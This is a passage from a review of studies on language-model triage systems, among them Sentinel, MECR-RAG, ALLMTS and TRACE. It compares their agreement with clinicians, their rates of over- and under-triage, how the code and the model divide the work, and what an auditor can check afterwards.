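The clinicians each re-rated 20 of their own readings and were consistent on 75.8% of them on average. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent was more consistent than most of the clinicians, but three of the six clinicians scored above 83%. The clinicians also re-rated a harder set of readings. The agent answered "urgent" or "emergency" about 10% of the time in its own repeat test, compared with 33% of the time on the 500 readings from which the clinicians' repeats came. A fair comparison would test both on the same readings.

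### Comparison with thresholds

For the main test, three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated 500 readings from 340 patients, with three clinicians rating each reading. They could see 30-day charts, diagnoses, a year of clinical notes and summaries of recent calls, but not each other's ratings or any automated result. Two clinicians rating the same reading agreed on the level 59.7% of the time, and all three agreed on 214 readings (42.8%). Kim and colleagues excluded the 33 readings on which all three chose different levels, and used the majority vote on the other 467 as the reference standard.

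They then compared the agent with two simpler programs. One combined fixed cut-offs from clinical guidelines with a version of NEWS2 adapted to home devices. The other was the 30-day personal baseline, which called a reading "urgent" if it was more than three standard deviations from the patient's mean and "emergency" if more than four. It also checked for sudden changes and for several unusual readings in a row. The table groups "urgent" and "emergency" together as readings that need prompt action.

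| Method | Caught, of 104 needing prompt action | Left unflagged, of 363 others | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 102 (98.1%) | 215 (59.2%) | 148 |
| 30-day baseline | 19 (18.3%) | 341 (93.9%) | 22 |
| Sentinel | 92 (88.5%) | 311 (85.7%) | 52 |

Sentinel clearly beats the 30-day baseline. When choosing among four levels, the baseline matched the clinicians on 50.1% of readings, while labelling every reading "not an issue" would have matched them on 51.8%. Looser cut-offs would have caught more, so this result applies to only one setting of the baseline.

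Sentinel missed 10 more readings that needed prompt action than the fixed thresholds did, but raised 96 fewer false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss is less than 9.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who considers a miss 19 times as bad should prefer the fixed thresholds, provided that the staff can keep up with the alerts. If they cannot, each false alarm does more harm, which favours Sentinel. Sentinel can also rank its alerts. The fixed program labelled all 24 emergencies "urgent", along with 226 other readings, so a nurse would not know whom to phone first.

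Neither program resembles the learned risk scores used in emergency departments. They also used little beyond vital signs and a few diagnoses, while the agent read medications, notes and hospital stays. The study therefore shows that an agent with a great deal of context can improve on simple alerts, but not that a written standard is better than a good learned score with access to the same records.

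### Comparison with clinicians

Grouping the top two levels hides weaker results for each. The agent matched the majority's exact level for 69.4% of readings. It caught 23 of the 24 emergencies, but the majority agreed with only 41% of its 56 emergency labels (its precision). It correctly labeled just 45 of the 80 urgent readings, or 56%.

Much of this is confusion between neighbouring levels. The published totals imply that the agent raised 23 or 24 of the urgent readings to "emergency" and put 11 or 12 at "monitor" or below. Over-triage was more common than under-triage (105 readings against 38), and only two readings were under-triaged by two levels or more. Still, a service that acted on these labels would phone 33 patients within an hour whom the majority did not consider emergencies, along with 23 whom it did.

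Kim and colleagues also compared the agent with individual clinicians. They took each clinician out of the panel in turn and used the other two as the reference whenever those two agreed. The agent caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24 of 40. The 40 comparisons come from only 24 readings, because an emergency on which all three clinicians agreed counts three times, once for each clinician taken out. The totals imply that all three agreed on 8 of the 24 readings. On the other 16, one clinician had chosen a lower level.

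The agent's lead comes partly from its lower threshold for calling a reading an emergency. It used the "emergency" label more than twice as often as the majority did, and a rater who uses a label more freely will miss fewer cases that deserve it. One nurse practitioner also caught 20 of 21 readings that needed prompt action, while the agent caught 19 of the same 21, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that the agent beat every clinician on both measures. However, that nurse practitioner caught only one of eight emergencies and over-triaged a third of all readings.

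When an agent and a panel disagree, the panel may be wrong. Each clinician's median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds, which is quick for a patient with a year of notes. So Kim and colleagues asked two more physicians to review the 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels above the majority. One physician fully supported the agent's level in 7 cases and the other in 11. In most of the remaining cases, they chose a level between the agent's and the majority's. After discussion, they fully supported the agent's level in 11 cases and chose an intermediate level in the other 6.

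This is decent evidence that the majority had missed something in several of these cases, including some of the 9 it rated "not an issue". It is weaker evidence that the agent was right, because the physicians could read the agent's full reasoning before they decided. A fluent argument for escalation, with the alarming facts picked out, may well sway a reader. Kim and colleagues could have tested for this by showing one of the physicians the record alone. They also did not ask for a second look at the 38 under-triaged readings, so the review could only make the agent look better.

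Two language models sorted the disagreements over all 105 over-triaged readings into types. One was Claude Opus 4.6, which had also made the triage decisions. The largest groups were wide swings in blood pressure (25 readings) and trends over several days (20).

AnsibleHealth funded the study and supplied the patients and the system, and its founder designed the architecture. The six clinicians whose votes form the reference standard are coauthors. Nobody outside the company has replicated the counts, though these ties don't make them wrong. Kim and colleagues did not follow the patients, so it is unknown whether the agent's alerts would have prevented any hospital stays. They plan a prospective study of hospital admissions and deaths.

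### When the prompt only names the standard

A weaker form of this design names the standard and relies on the model to recall its contents. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, using the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Physicians had assigned each patient an Emergency Severity Index level on arrival. The researchers turned the records into short English descriptions and gave them to seven models, with an instruction to "carefully apply the distinctions and decision-making algorithms" of the index. The prompt included none of those distinctions or algorithms and did not name an edition of the index.

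In the table, a negative average difference means that the model chose more urgent levels than the physicians.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
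| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

All seven models received the same instruction but applied different thresholds. On average, Grok placed patients three quarters of a level higher than the physicians did, and GPT-5 Instant placed them only slightly higher. A small average difference does not mean a model is accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average difference but also the lowest kappa.

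The missing text may not fully explain these scores, because the models had other disadvantages. They had only the physicians' written records, while the physicians had seen the patients. Some records lacked vital signs, which the index uses at its last decision point. The reference standard was usually one physician's decision. The prompt also asked for a referral clinic in Greek capital letters and a prediction of admission, all in a fixed format, and the researchers discarded between 2.1% and 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, because they did not fit that format. These models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may reproduce the index more accurately.

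A smaller German study suggests that how a prompt presents the index matters a good deal. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared model and nurse decisions for 16,107 adults who walked into one emergency department. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a structured prompt that took the model through the decision step by step came close to the top, at 0.747. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of guidance seems to matter more than a model's size or architecture. However, a prompt that guides a model through an algorithm both gives it criteria and makes it reason in a certain order, and either could explain the better score. Answers also varied substantially in 23% of the cases when the researchers repeated them.

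### Retrieving rules together with past cases

Sentinel's guidelines are short enough to include in full every time. Longer standards need a search step, which can also retrieve past cases. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes MECR-RAG, a system that retrieves sections of Hong Kong's emergency triage guidelines along with cases of earlier patients from the same hospital. The guidelines have five categories, with immediate treatment for category 1 and target times of 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes for categories 2 to 5.

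The system works in five stages:

1. The model condenses the triage nurse's note into a short summary.
2. It reads a list of guideline sections, each with a brief synopsis, and picks up to two that seem relevant, giving preference to life-threatening conditions.
3. It predicts which specialty will treat the patient, such as surgery or orthopaedics.
4. A search program looks through 3,000 past visits for patients of the same age group and specialty, and returns those whose summaries are most similar.
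5. The model proposes one category from the general category definitions, another from the guideline sections and a third from the past cases. It then reconciles them into a final category and explains which source counted most.

Wong and Wong tested this on 236 visits, using the model DeepSeek-V3. Two senior triage nurses had rated each visit from the information available on arrival, and a third settled their disagreements. The system reached a weighted kappa of 0.902 and chose the nurses' exact category in 80.2% of cases. The same model without retrieval reached 0.801 and 54.2%. Agreement between the two senior nurses was 0.887.

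Most of the gain came from less over-triage. When the categories were grouped into immediate (1 and 2), urgent (3) and non-urgent (4 and 5), over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30. Under-triage barely changed, from 4 patients to 3, but the kind of error did, judging from the published figures. Without retrieval, the model sent four urgent patients to the non-urgent queue and under-triaged no immediate patients. With retrieval, it sent no urgent patients to the non-urgent queue but placed three of the 46 immediate patients in the urgent group, where the target time is 30 minutes. Three patients are too few to establish a pattern, but they are among those for whom a delay is most dangerous, and a total count of under-triage does not separate them from less urgent patients.

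Unlike the Sentinel study, this one also compared the triage decisions with patients' later outcomes. Of 226 patients with enough follow-up, 130 needed admission, substantial treatment or more. The system had put 95.4% of these patients in the top three categories, compared with 90.0% for the nurses who originally triaged them and 93.8% for the model without retrieval. Of the 96 patients with milder clinical courses, the system put 77 in less urgent categories, compared with 78 for the nurses and 66 for the model without retrieval. These results come from one hospital, and only 13 patients had the most severe clinical course.

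Wong and Wong also tested the system with each of its two sources alone. Guideline sections improved on the model without retrieval, past cases improved on it more, and both together did best. Only the full system was significantly better than the model without retrieval under their strict statistical test. Guideline sections helped most in category 1, where the rules describe recognisable emergencies. Past cases helped most in categories 3 and 4, which cover most patients and where nurses find it hardest to choose between categories.

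Unlike a written standard, past cases guide the agent by showing how this hospital's nurses actually triage, including habits that aren't in any guideline and perhaps some that the guidelines' editors would reject. In that respect they resemble a learned threshold, except that a person can read the individual cases. Each case includes the category a nurse chose at the time, and nobody checked those choices before they went into the database. If the guidelines changed tomorrow, the 3,000 cases would still reflect the old practice.

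### What the model still decides, and why the effect of the text is unknown

In all three designs, the model makes the final decision. In the Greek study, it also supplied the criteria, from what it had learned about the index in training. Sentinel's model receives the criteria but chooses which records to open, which earlier reading to compare with, and whether a risk is "possible". In MECR-RAG, the model decides which rules are relevant and what to do when a rule and a past case point to different categories. If it picks the wrong two guideline sections, it makes the decision without the right ones.

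The scores do not establish that a written standard improves triage, because the studies used different patients, scales, models and reference standards. Scores were at most 0.467 when the prompt only named the standard, compared with 0.778 for Sentinel and 0.902 for MECR-RAG. But even closely related models scored very differently across studies, with DeepSeek v3.1 at 0.467 in Thessaloniki and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.801 in Hong Kong before any retrieval. The table of category definitions in the Hong Kong prompt may have helped, but so may the fuller notes, the reference standard agreed by senior nurses, or the test set. The test set included extra patients from the rarer categories, and weighted kappa tends to be higher when cases are spread more widely across the scale.

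None of the studies varies only the written text. Kim and colleagues never ran Sentinel without its severity guidelines, so its results reflect the model, tools, records and text together. Nedos and colleagues never supplied the text. Wong and Wong come closest with their guideline-only version, but the version they compared it with already contained the category definitions, so the difference measures the benefit of adding detailed rules to a basic standard. That difference was too small to pass their test.

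The results with other models do hint that the supplied material as a whole had an effect. Without retrieval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.840, 0.801 and 0.778. With it, they scored 0.890, 0.902 and 0.890. The scores moved closer together, as one would expect if the models used the rules and cases in place of some of what they had learned in training. But two of the three models were run only once, and the past cases may account for most of the effect.

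Two studies from other areas of medicine compare models given different amounts of written guidance. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, an evaluation of 23 models, compares a simple prompt with an advanced one. The simple prompt lists five categories and their maximum waiting times. The advanced prompt adds examples of conditions for each category, but it also tells the model to reason step by step and to ignore pain, so any of these changes could cause a difference in the results. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, a study of how models choose brain scans and similar imaging, has a better design that separates the effect of the guideline more clearly. The models answered questions about the same patients with no guideline, with the name of a guideline, and with the complete guideline attached.

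For Sentinel, that design would use the same 500 readings, model and tools in every run. One run would give the agent only the names of the four levels and their response times, and another would add the definitions, examples, tie-breakers and guardrails. Each would need to be repeated several times, since the agent can reach different decisions on the same reading. Any difference beyond that variation would be the effect of the written criteria, and comparing the decisions with the clinicians' ratings would show whether the criteria improved them.

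## How can code apply the standard while the model only reads the case?

Once every question in a telephone triage guideline has a yes or no answer, a simple program can work out the disposition. Getting those answers from a nurse's note is difficult because the note is free text. ALLMTS, which Janiszewski and colleagues described in October 2026, uses a language model only to pick a guideline and answer its questions. Ordinary code then derives the disposition from the answers.

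### From a note to a disposition

The input is a note in the form that nurses write during a call. In the test set, the median note has 81 words. ALLMTS processes each note in seven steps:

1. The model (GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort) extracts the patient's age and sex, but only if the note states them.
2. The model extracts the main reason for the call and any secondary reasons. The chief complaint counts as the main reason unless the note mentions something clearly more urgent.
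3. Code uses the age and sex to drop guidelines that cannot apply. A search program then compares the note and the main reason with the titles of the remaining guidelines, out of 314 in total, and keeps the 50 closest in meaning.
4. The model reads a short description of each of the 50 and selects one. If two fit, it should prefer the one for the more specific part of the body, but a life-threatening condition takes precedence.
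5. The model answers every question in the chosen guideline with true or false. A finding that the note does not mention counts as absent.
6. Code combines the parts of compound questions, applies any exceptions, and takes the first true answer from the most urgent disposition down.
7. If that question links to another guideline, code switches to it and repeats steps 5 and 6. It allows up to five switches and never returns to a guideline it has already used.

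Steps 4 and 5 restrict what the model can write. In step 4 it can return only one of the 50 titles, or none if nothing is relevant, so it cannot invent a guideline. In step 5 it fills in a form with one field per question, so it cannot reword a question or add one. It can still pick the wrong title or give the wrong answer.

Janiszewski and colleagues write a guideline as an ordered list of dispositions, each with its own ordered list of questions:

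D = ⟨d_1, …, d_m⟩ and Q_j = ⟨q_j,1, …, q_j,n_j⟩

Here d_1 is the most urgent disposition, usually an ambulance, and Q_j holds the questions that would justify disposition d_j. If a_j,i is the answer to question q_j,i, the code returns the disposition d_j* for which

j* = min { j : a_j,i is true for at least one i }

If no answer is true anywhere, there is no such j, and the system returns no disposition.

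Some answers are themselves small calculations. For the question about vomiting blood, let v stand for vomiting, b for blood or black material in the vomit, and e for the exception (a few red streaks on one occasion). The answer is then

a = v AND b AND NOT e

A caller who saw a few red streaks once therefore gets a "false", although v and b both hold.

Telephone nurses already follow the rule of the first positive answer, but they can stop at that answer, while ALLMTS answers all the questions before applying the rule. The publisher's guide for nurses, Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), covers the set for doctors' offices, while ALLMTS uses the after-hours set.

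But nurses also have discretion that the code lacks. They may choose a more urgent disposition because a patient has a complicated history or lives far from care. Under the guide, a patient who sounds very sick or weak should come in immediately, even if no other question is positive. In 5% to 10% of calls, nurses need two protocols, for example for a cough and a toothache, and they give the caller the more urgent disposition. ALLMTS can switch from one guideline to another, but it does not work through two and compare the results.

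### A worked case

One of the 50 test cases that Janiszewski and colleagues released concerns a 59-year-old woman with high cholesterol. Half an hour ago, her left arm suddenly became weak. She dropped a pan and could not lift the arm or move her fingers. Her arm recovered completely within five minutes and is normal now. She has no headache and no trouble speaking or seeing. The correct disposition is "Go to ED (emergency department) Now", one step below calling an ambulance.

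The model would extract her age, her sex and her main reason for calling, sudden arm weakness. Suppose it then selects a guideline on neurological problems. The after-hours wording is confidential, but Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content publishes two questions from the office-hours guideline "Neurologic Deficit". The table paraphrases them and adds two invented ones to complete the example.

| Disposition | Question | Wording | Answer |
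|---|---|---|---|
| Call EMS 911 Now | Sudden numbness on one side of the body, present now? | Based on the office-hours guideline | False |
| Call EMS 911 Now | Sudden weakness on one side of the body, present now? | Invented | False |
| Go to ED Now | Sudden weakness or numbness on one side of the body, now gone? | Invented | True |
| Go to Office Now | Gradual weakness on one side of the body, present now, unless it has lasted more than four weeks? | Based on the office-hours guideline | False |

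The first true answer is in the third row, so the code returns "Go to ED Now".

The result depends mostly on the words "present now". A model that took "30 minutes ago" to mean the weakness was continuing would answer "true" in the second row, and the code would call an ambulance. A model that dismissed the episode because the arm was back to normal might answer "false" in the third row. The code would then move on to less urgent questions and might find nothing. It would not detect either mistake, because it never receives the note. Lu and colleagues make the same point about treatment guidelines, that a rule executor is only as reliable as the patient information it receives.

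### How one wrong answer becomes a wrong disposition

A false "yes" to a question above the right level causes over-triage whatever the other answers are, unless the question only links to another guideline. A missed "yes" causes under-triage only if no other question at the same level or above is answered "yes". The two errors therefore have very different effects, even if the model makes them equally often.

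Suppose N questions stand above the right level, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each of them with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of over-triage is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If there are 30 questions above a patient's correct level and the model gets each one wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance that it sends the patient to a more urgent level than necessary is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. With 60 questions, the chance is 26%. The mildest cases are most at risk because they have the most questions above them.

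For under-triage, suppose that exactly one question at the right level applies to the patient, and the model misses it with probability m. Leaving aside lucky errors at the same level, the chance of under-triage is

(1 − f)^N × m

With m also at 0.5%, this is 0.86 × 0.005, or about 0.4%. The same error rate produces over-triage more than thirty times as often as under-triage. This bias may be reasonable for a service where missed emergencies are the main concern, but it results from the length of the list, not from anyone weighing the harms of the two errors.

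Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads when a symptom began may get several questions wrong at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer patients. If errors always came in groups of three, 30 questions would behave like 10, and over-triage would fall from 14% to about 5%. ALLMTS over-triaged only about 2% of its test cases. If errors were independent and each case had 30 questions above the right level, that rate would require a false "yes" on about one question in 1,500.

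The system in *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows the upward bias more clearly. A language model turned three medical guidelines into decision trees, which people then checked. A program walks down each tree and asks the model a yes-or-no question at every node, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a severe headache that peaks within seconds). Some nodes need a count, such as at least two of three features of migraine. For these, the model judges each feature separately and the program counts how many are present.

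The trees put the most urgent conditions first. When Deng and colleagues ran them on 323 synthetic patients with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the program tended to stop before reaching the end of the correct path. False "yes" answers near the top would produce this pattern. In the headache cases, the model had trouble with negation, and the system often referred patients whose notes said "denies neurological deficits". In the back pain cases, it had trouble with time, such as whether pain that began within 12 weeks was a first episode or had failed to improve. Prostate cancer was easier because many of its questions compare a blood test result with a number.

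The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1. In the abstract, F1 scores for deciding whether to refer a patient range from 0.85 to 1.00. Scores for choosing the exact pathway are 0.47 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. In the detailed results, the lowest referral score is 0.90 rather than 0.85, and the headache pathway score is 0.44 rather than 0.47.

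The referral scores look much better than they are. All 99 back pain patients needed some action that counted as a referral, so a program that referred everybody would also score 1.00. For headache, referring everybody would score 0.87, so the abstract's 0.85 cannot be right if the system missed no referrals, as Deng and colleagues report. The published precision of 82% implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of the 30 headache patients who did not need a referral. The pathway scores are more informative and suggest that a readable tree does not help much when the model gives the wrong answers at its nodes.

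Building the tree can also introduce errors. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a guideline required or grouped separate assessments in one node, so the researchers had to correct the results. ALLMTS avoids most of this work because its guidelines already consist of ordered questions.

### How much the code adds

Janiszewski and colleagues compared ALLMTS with three simpler ways of using the same model. The first gave the model only the list of dispositions and their definitions. The second also let it search the web. The third gave it the full text of the guideline that ALLMTS's selection steps had chosen and let it pick a disposition itself. The last two columns of the table cover the 50 released cases, a subset of the full 566.

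| Method | Exact disposition, 566 cases | Under-triage | Over-triage | Exact disposition, 50 cases | Right level in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% | 42% | 28 of 50 |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% | 38% | 28 of 50 |
| Model reading the chosen guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% | 94% | 43 of 50 |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% | 98% | 47 of 50 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the model the right text. Accuracy rises by 43 percentage points when the model can read the chosen guideline and by another 5 points when code applies it. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of a written standard, which the studies of Sentinel and the Emergency Severity Index did not do. However, the guideline also narrows the choice to its own dispositions, while the unaided model had to choose from the full list.

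The extra 5 points amount to roughly 28 cases, which is probably too many to be chance. This gain combines the effects of answering each question separately, applying the rule of the first positive answer, and switching between guidelines. Janiszewski and colleagues removed all three together, so it is unclear which matters most.

Some of the errors are also less serious than they look in the table. The test cases use 14 dispositions, several of which are similar, such as "Go to ED Now" and "Go to ED/UCC Now (or PCP Triage)", which also allows an urgent care centre or a doctor's judgment. When the model alone chose among five broad levels of urgency, it scored 67%. When the exact dispositions were converted to the same five levels, ALLMTS scored 96% and the model reading the guideline scored 94%. The code's advantage over the model reading the guideline shrinks to about 2 points when only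 large differences in urgency count.

The researchers also ran each method ten times on the 50 cases and scored the results on the five broad levels. ALLMTS was right every time for 47 cases and changed its answer for the other 3. The model reading the guideline changed its answer for 6, and the model alone for 10. Since code returns the same disposition for the same answers, the variation in ALLMTS must come from the model's part of the work. The model alone also got 12 cases wrong in every run, so a majority vote over several runs would not have corrected them.

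Five expert telephone nurses chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time on the same 50 cases, an average of about 47 each. ALLMTS got 49 right, and the model reading the guideline got 47. The two-case difference between ALLMTS and the nurses is too small to show that ALLMTS is better. The nurses' answers were also used in validating the cases, so the comparison was not independent.

The larger problem is circularity, because the team at LaGrange Medical Software that writes the guidelines also wrote the test cases. A language model drafted each case around a single question, a nurse editor revised the draft, and a second editor reviewed it independently. The writers made sure each note had enough detail to settle which question should be the first positive one. The correct answer is, by design, whatever the guideline prescribes. The unaided model's answer was marked wrong if it differed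 from the guideline, even if there was a good clinical reason for the difference.

Janiszewski's employer, the software company Vstorm, was LaGrange's development partner, and Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. The circularity mainly affects the comparison between 95% and 47%, because only one side had access to the standard that defined the right answers. The comparison between 95% and 90% is fairer, since the model could read the same guideline both times, but cases built around one decisive question probably still favour a system that answers one question at a time. ALLMTS was much less accurate on vignettes from outside sources.

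### The same comparison on real messages

Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families after hospital stays in India, has tested a similar design on messages from its own patients. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called TRACE, which decides whether a WhatsApp message reports an emergency. A model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) translates the message into English, then uses a fixed vocabulary to identify symptoms and extracts facts such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Clinicians wrote the vocabulary, which maps 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms.

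Code then applies 231 rules, also written by clinicians. A seizure is always an emergency. For a woman enrolled in antenatal care, burning urination is an emergency only if she also has a fever, and reduced movement of the baby is an emergency from the second trimester onwards. The model's instructions don't include these rules. It lists what the message describes, whereas in ALLMTS the model answers the standard's questions itself.

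Jagga and colleagues compared four versions on 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies. Two clinicians labelled the messages, and the senior clinician settled disagreements. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, among 280 others |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model reading the written rules | 123 | 87 |
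| TRACE, with the model extracting symptoms only | 119 | 71 |
| TRACE (code applying the written rules) | 119 | 73 |

The detailed rules caught about 40 emergencies that the old list missed, but also raised more false alarms. Moving the rules from the prompt into code made no measurable difference to accuracy. Compared with the model reading the rules in the prompt, TRACE missed four more emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms, but both differences could be due to chance. Having the model extract facts about the patient as well as symptoms also brought no measurable gain.

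As with ALLMTS, most of the gain came from better text. ALLMTS gained a little more from code, perhaps because its guidelines have many levels and a model that reads a whole guideline can lose track of their order. TRACE has only two outcomes, so this problem does not arise. The messages were also harder to interpret than the notes in the ALLMTS test. They were short and often mixed languages, and the two clinicians agreed on only 83% of all the messages they labelled. Code that applies the rules more reliably cannot prevent many mistakes if most of them come from misreading the messages.

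Two errors from TRACE's development show that the model's reading and the code's rules can fail separately. A pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the code found no emergency because its rule covered only women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies. Another woman asked what to do if there were swelling on her unborn baby's lungs. The model wrongly extracted breathing difficulty as the woman's own symptom, and the code correctly applied its rule to that symptom.

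Since June 2026, TRACE has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as unnecessary, whereas the clinicians' labels contradicted 38% of its flags on the test set (73 of 192). The live rate may be lower because the messages are easier to judge, because busy nurses leave many wrong flags unmarked, or both. Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but they can only report the ones they notice. Jagga and colleagues do not yet know how the system affects patients' health.

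### Other ways to divide the work

Criteria applied by code are not necessarily readable. *SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract symptoms from free text and match them to a list that experts maintain. A separate program then ranks possible diagnoses, always giving the same ranking for the same symptoms. In a test on 42 written cases in children's neurology, the program ranked the diagnosis that four specialists had agreed on first in 71% of cases and among the top five in 88%.

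The experts' list shows which symptoms belong to which disease, but the formula that weighs them is a trade secret. A doctor outside the company could repeat a result but couldn't work out why one diagnosis ranked above another. In this respect, the ranking program is more like a learned score than a written triage standard. It also outputs a list of diagnoses, so a triage service would need further rules to decide how soon someone should see the patient. Henry and colleagues do not report how well a model would have done on the same cases without the program, so the study does not show that the separation improved accuracy.

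Code can also control when the model may decide, while leaving the decision to the model. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model interviews the patient and another makes a diagnosis. Code blocks the second model until the interview has either covered eight topics, including when the symptom began, where it is and how severe it is, or reached 15 turns. This gate raised the average number of topics covered from 2.4 to 6.7. The average stayed below eight because some interviews reached the turn limit with topics still missing.

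The code counts a topic as covered as soon as the interviewer labels a question with it, before the patient has replied. An interview in which the patient answers "I don't know" eight times would still pass. The gate therefore guarantees that the interviewer asked about a topic, but not that the diagnosing model received any information about it.

The gate alone lowered diagnostic accuracy. In 150 simulated cases, all run with Llama 3.1 70B, the system found the right diagnosis in 38.0% without the gate and 32.7% with it. Accuracy rose to 49.3% only when the researchers also ran the diagnosing model five times. Srivastava and colleagues credit the combination of a complete interview and several samples. But they counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the pooled answers, and five attempts offer more chances to include it than one. They did not test five attempts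 without the gate, so the gate may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

A wider review seems at first to favour giving code as much power as possible. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, examined 21 studies that combined language models with explicit rules or structured medical knowledge. They sorted the systems into four types by how much authority the explicit part has over the model's output:

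| Type | What the explicit part does | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes facts that the model has extracted | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Supplies rules to the model | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Supplies relevant facts for each case | 26% |
| Iterative validation | Checks the model's answer and can reject it | 40% |

Like the first type, ALLMTS and TRACE have the model extract information before code takes over. That type showed the smallest gain, but this is weak evidence against their design because the review's examples mostly extract facts to build databases, without using a written standard to decide anything about a patient. In ALLMTS, the code has complete authority over the disposition, unlike a program that checks a model's answer.

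The medians are also weakly supported, because only 14 studies reported a comparison, and these were spread over four types and differed in tasks, measures and baselines. The one triage system whose scores Gorenshtein and colleagues highlight handled messages from a patient portal. It reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.27 for a prompt alone. That is an increase of about 226%, yet the review gives 125.6% as the largest improvement in any study. This system is also of the retrieval type, in which the model makes the final decision.

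The review's text rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they analysed their results, but its table gives 15 of them a low overall risk. Readers should probably treat the steady rise from 9% to 40% as a hypothesis until someone compares the four types on the same cases.

The most common failure, found in eight studies, was that the system's explicit knowledge had fallen behind current evidence. In seven studies, the system could not match ordinary language to its medical terms. One of these systems failed to recognise "liver gunk", a phrase that a nurse on the telephone would have asked about.

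## What can an auditor check, and what stays hidden?

An auditor who reviews a triage decision weeks later, perhaps after a complaint or a death, depends on what the system recorded at the time. The auditor can't settle a question as broad as "Why did it send this patient home?" from any record, but can get further with five narrower questions. The answers depend on how the system makes its decisions.

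| Question | Learned score | Standard given as text | Standard applied by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version was in force? | Version of the fitted model and its cut-off | Versions of the document, the prompt and the language model | Versions of the rules, the prompt and the language model |
| Which data did the system read? | A fixed list of inputs | The prompt and whatever the tool calls returned | The note or message in the prompt |
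| Which facts did it take from them? | The input values themselves | Only those the model mentions | Every answer or extracted fact, each in its own field |
| Which criterion decided? | Only the cut-off | The one the model names | The rule that the code applied |
| Did a person override the result? | Depends on the service's records | Depends on the service's records | Depends on the service's records |

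A reviewer can reproduce a learned score's decision exactly, because the same inputs and the same version give the same probability. Explaining the decision is harder. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a critical review, describes early risk scores as interpretable by construction. Developers of later learned models usually had to compute explanations after the fact, and critics consider these explanations unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

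When a triage standard is given to the model as text, an auditor can read the criteria but can't reliably reproduce the decision. Sentinel sometimes changes its answer between runs, so getting a different triage level on a rerun isn't evidence of tampering. Its log of tool calls shows that the agent fetched a medication list, but not whether the list affected the decision.

Under every design, the override record depends on staff taking the time to fill it in. An unmarked emergency flag in TRACE could mean that the nurse agreed or was too busy to mark it. Giving staff a button to confirm a result as well as one to reject it would distinguish these cases.

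### A sample audit record

Suppose a telephone service applies its standard by code. A nurse writes: "67-year-old man, takes a blood thinner. Vomited twice since 6 am, second time dark and grainy. No belly pain." In this invented standard, vomiting blood leads to the emergency department, and being too dizzy to stand leads to an ambulance. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Recorded value | What a reviewer can do |
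|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Vomiting", version 4.2, with a fingerprint of the file | Recompute the fingerprint from the archived file |
| Model | Name, version and prompt version | Trust the supplier that the name still refers to the same model |
| Data read | Full text of the note, saved at 09:14 | Read it, and trust that it reflects the call |
| Guideline chosen | "Vomiting" | Judge whether it fits the note |
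| Vomiting (v) | Yes: "Vomited twice since 6 am" | Check it against the note |
| Blood or black material (b) | Yes: "dark and grainy" | Find the words, then judge whether they suggest blood |
| Only a few red streaks, once (e) | No: not mentioned | Confirm that the note is silent |
| Too dizzy to stand | No: not mentioned | Confirm that the note is silent |
| Deciding question | v AND b AND NOT e = yes | Recompute it |
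| Disposition | Go to the emergency department now | Recompute it |
| Override | Changed to "call an ambulance" at 09:17: "too dizzy to stand when I asked" | Confirm the login and the time, and trust the reason |

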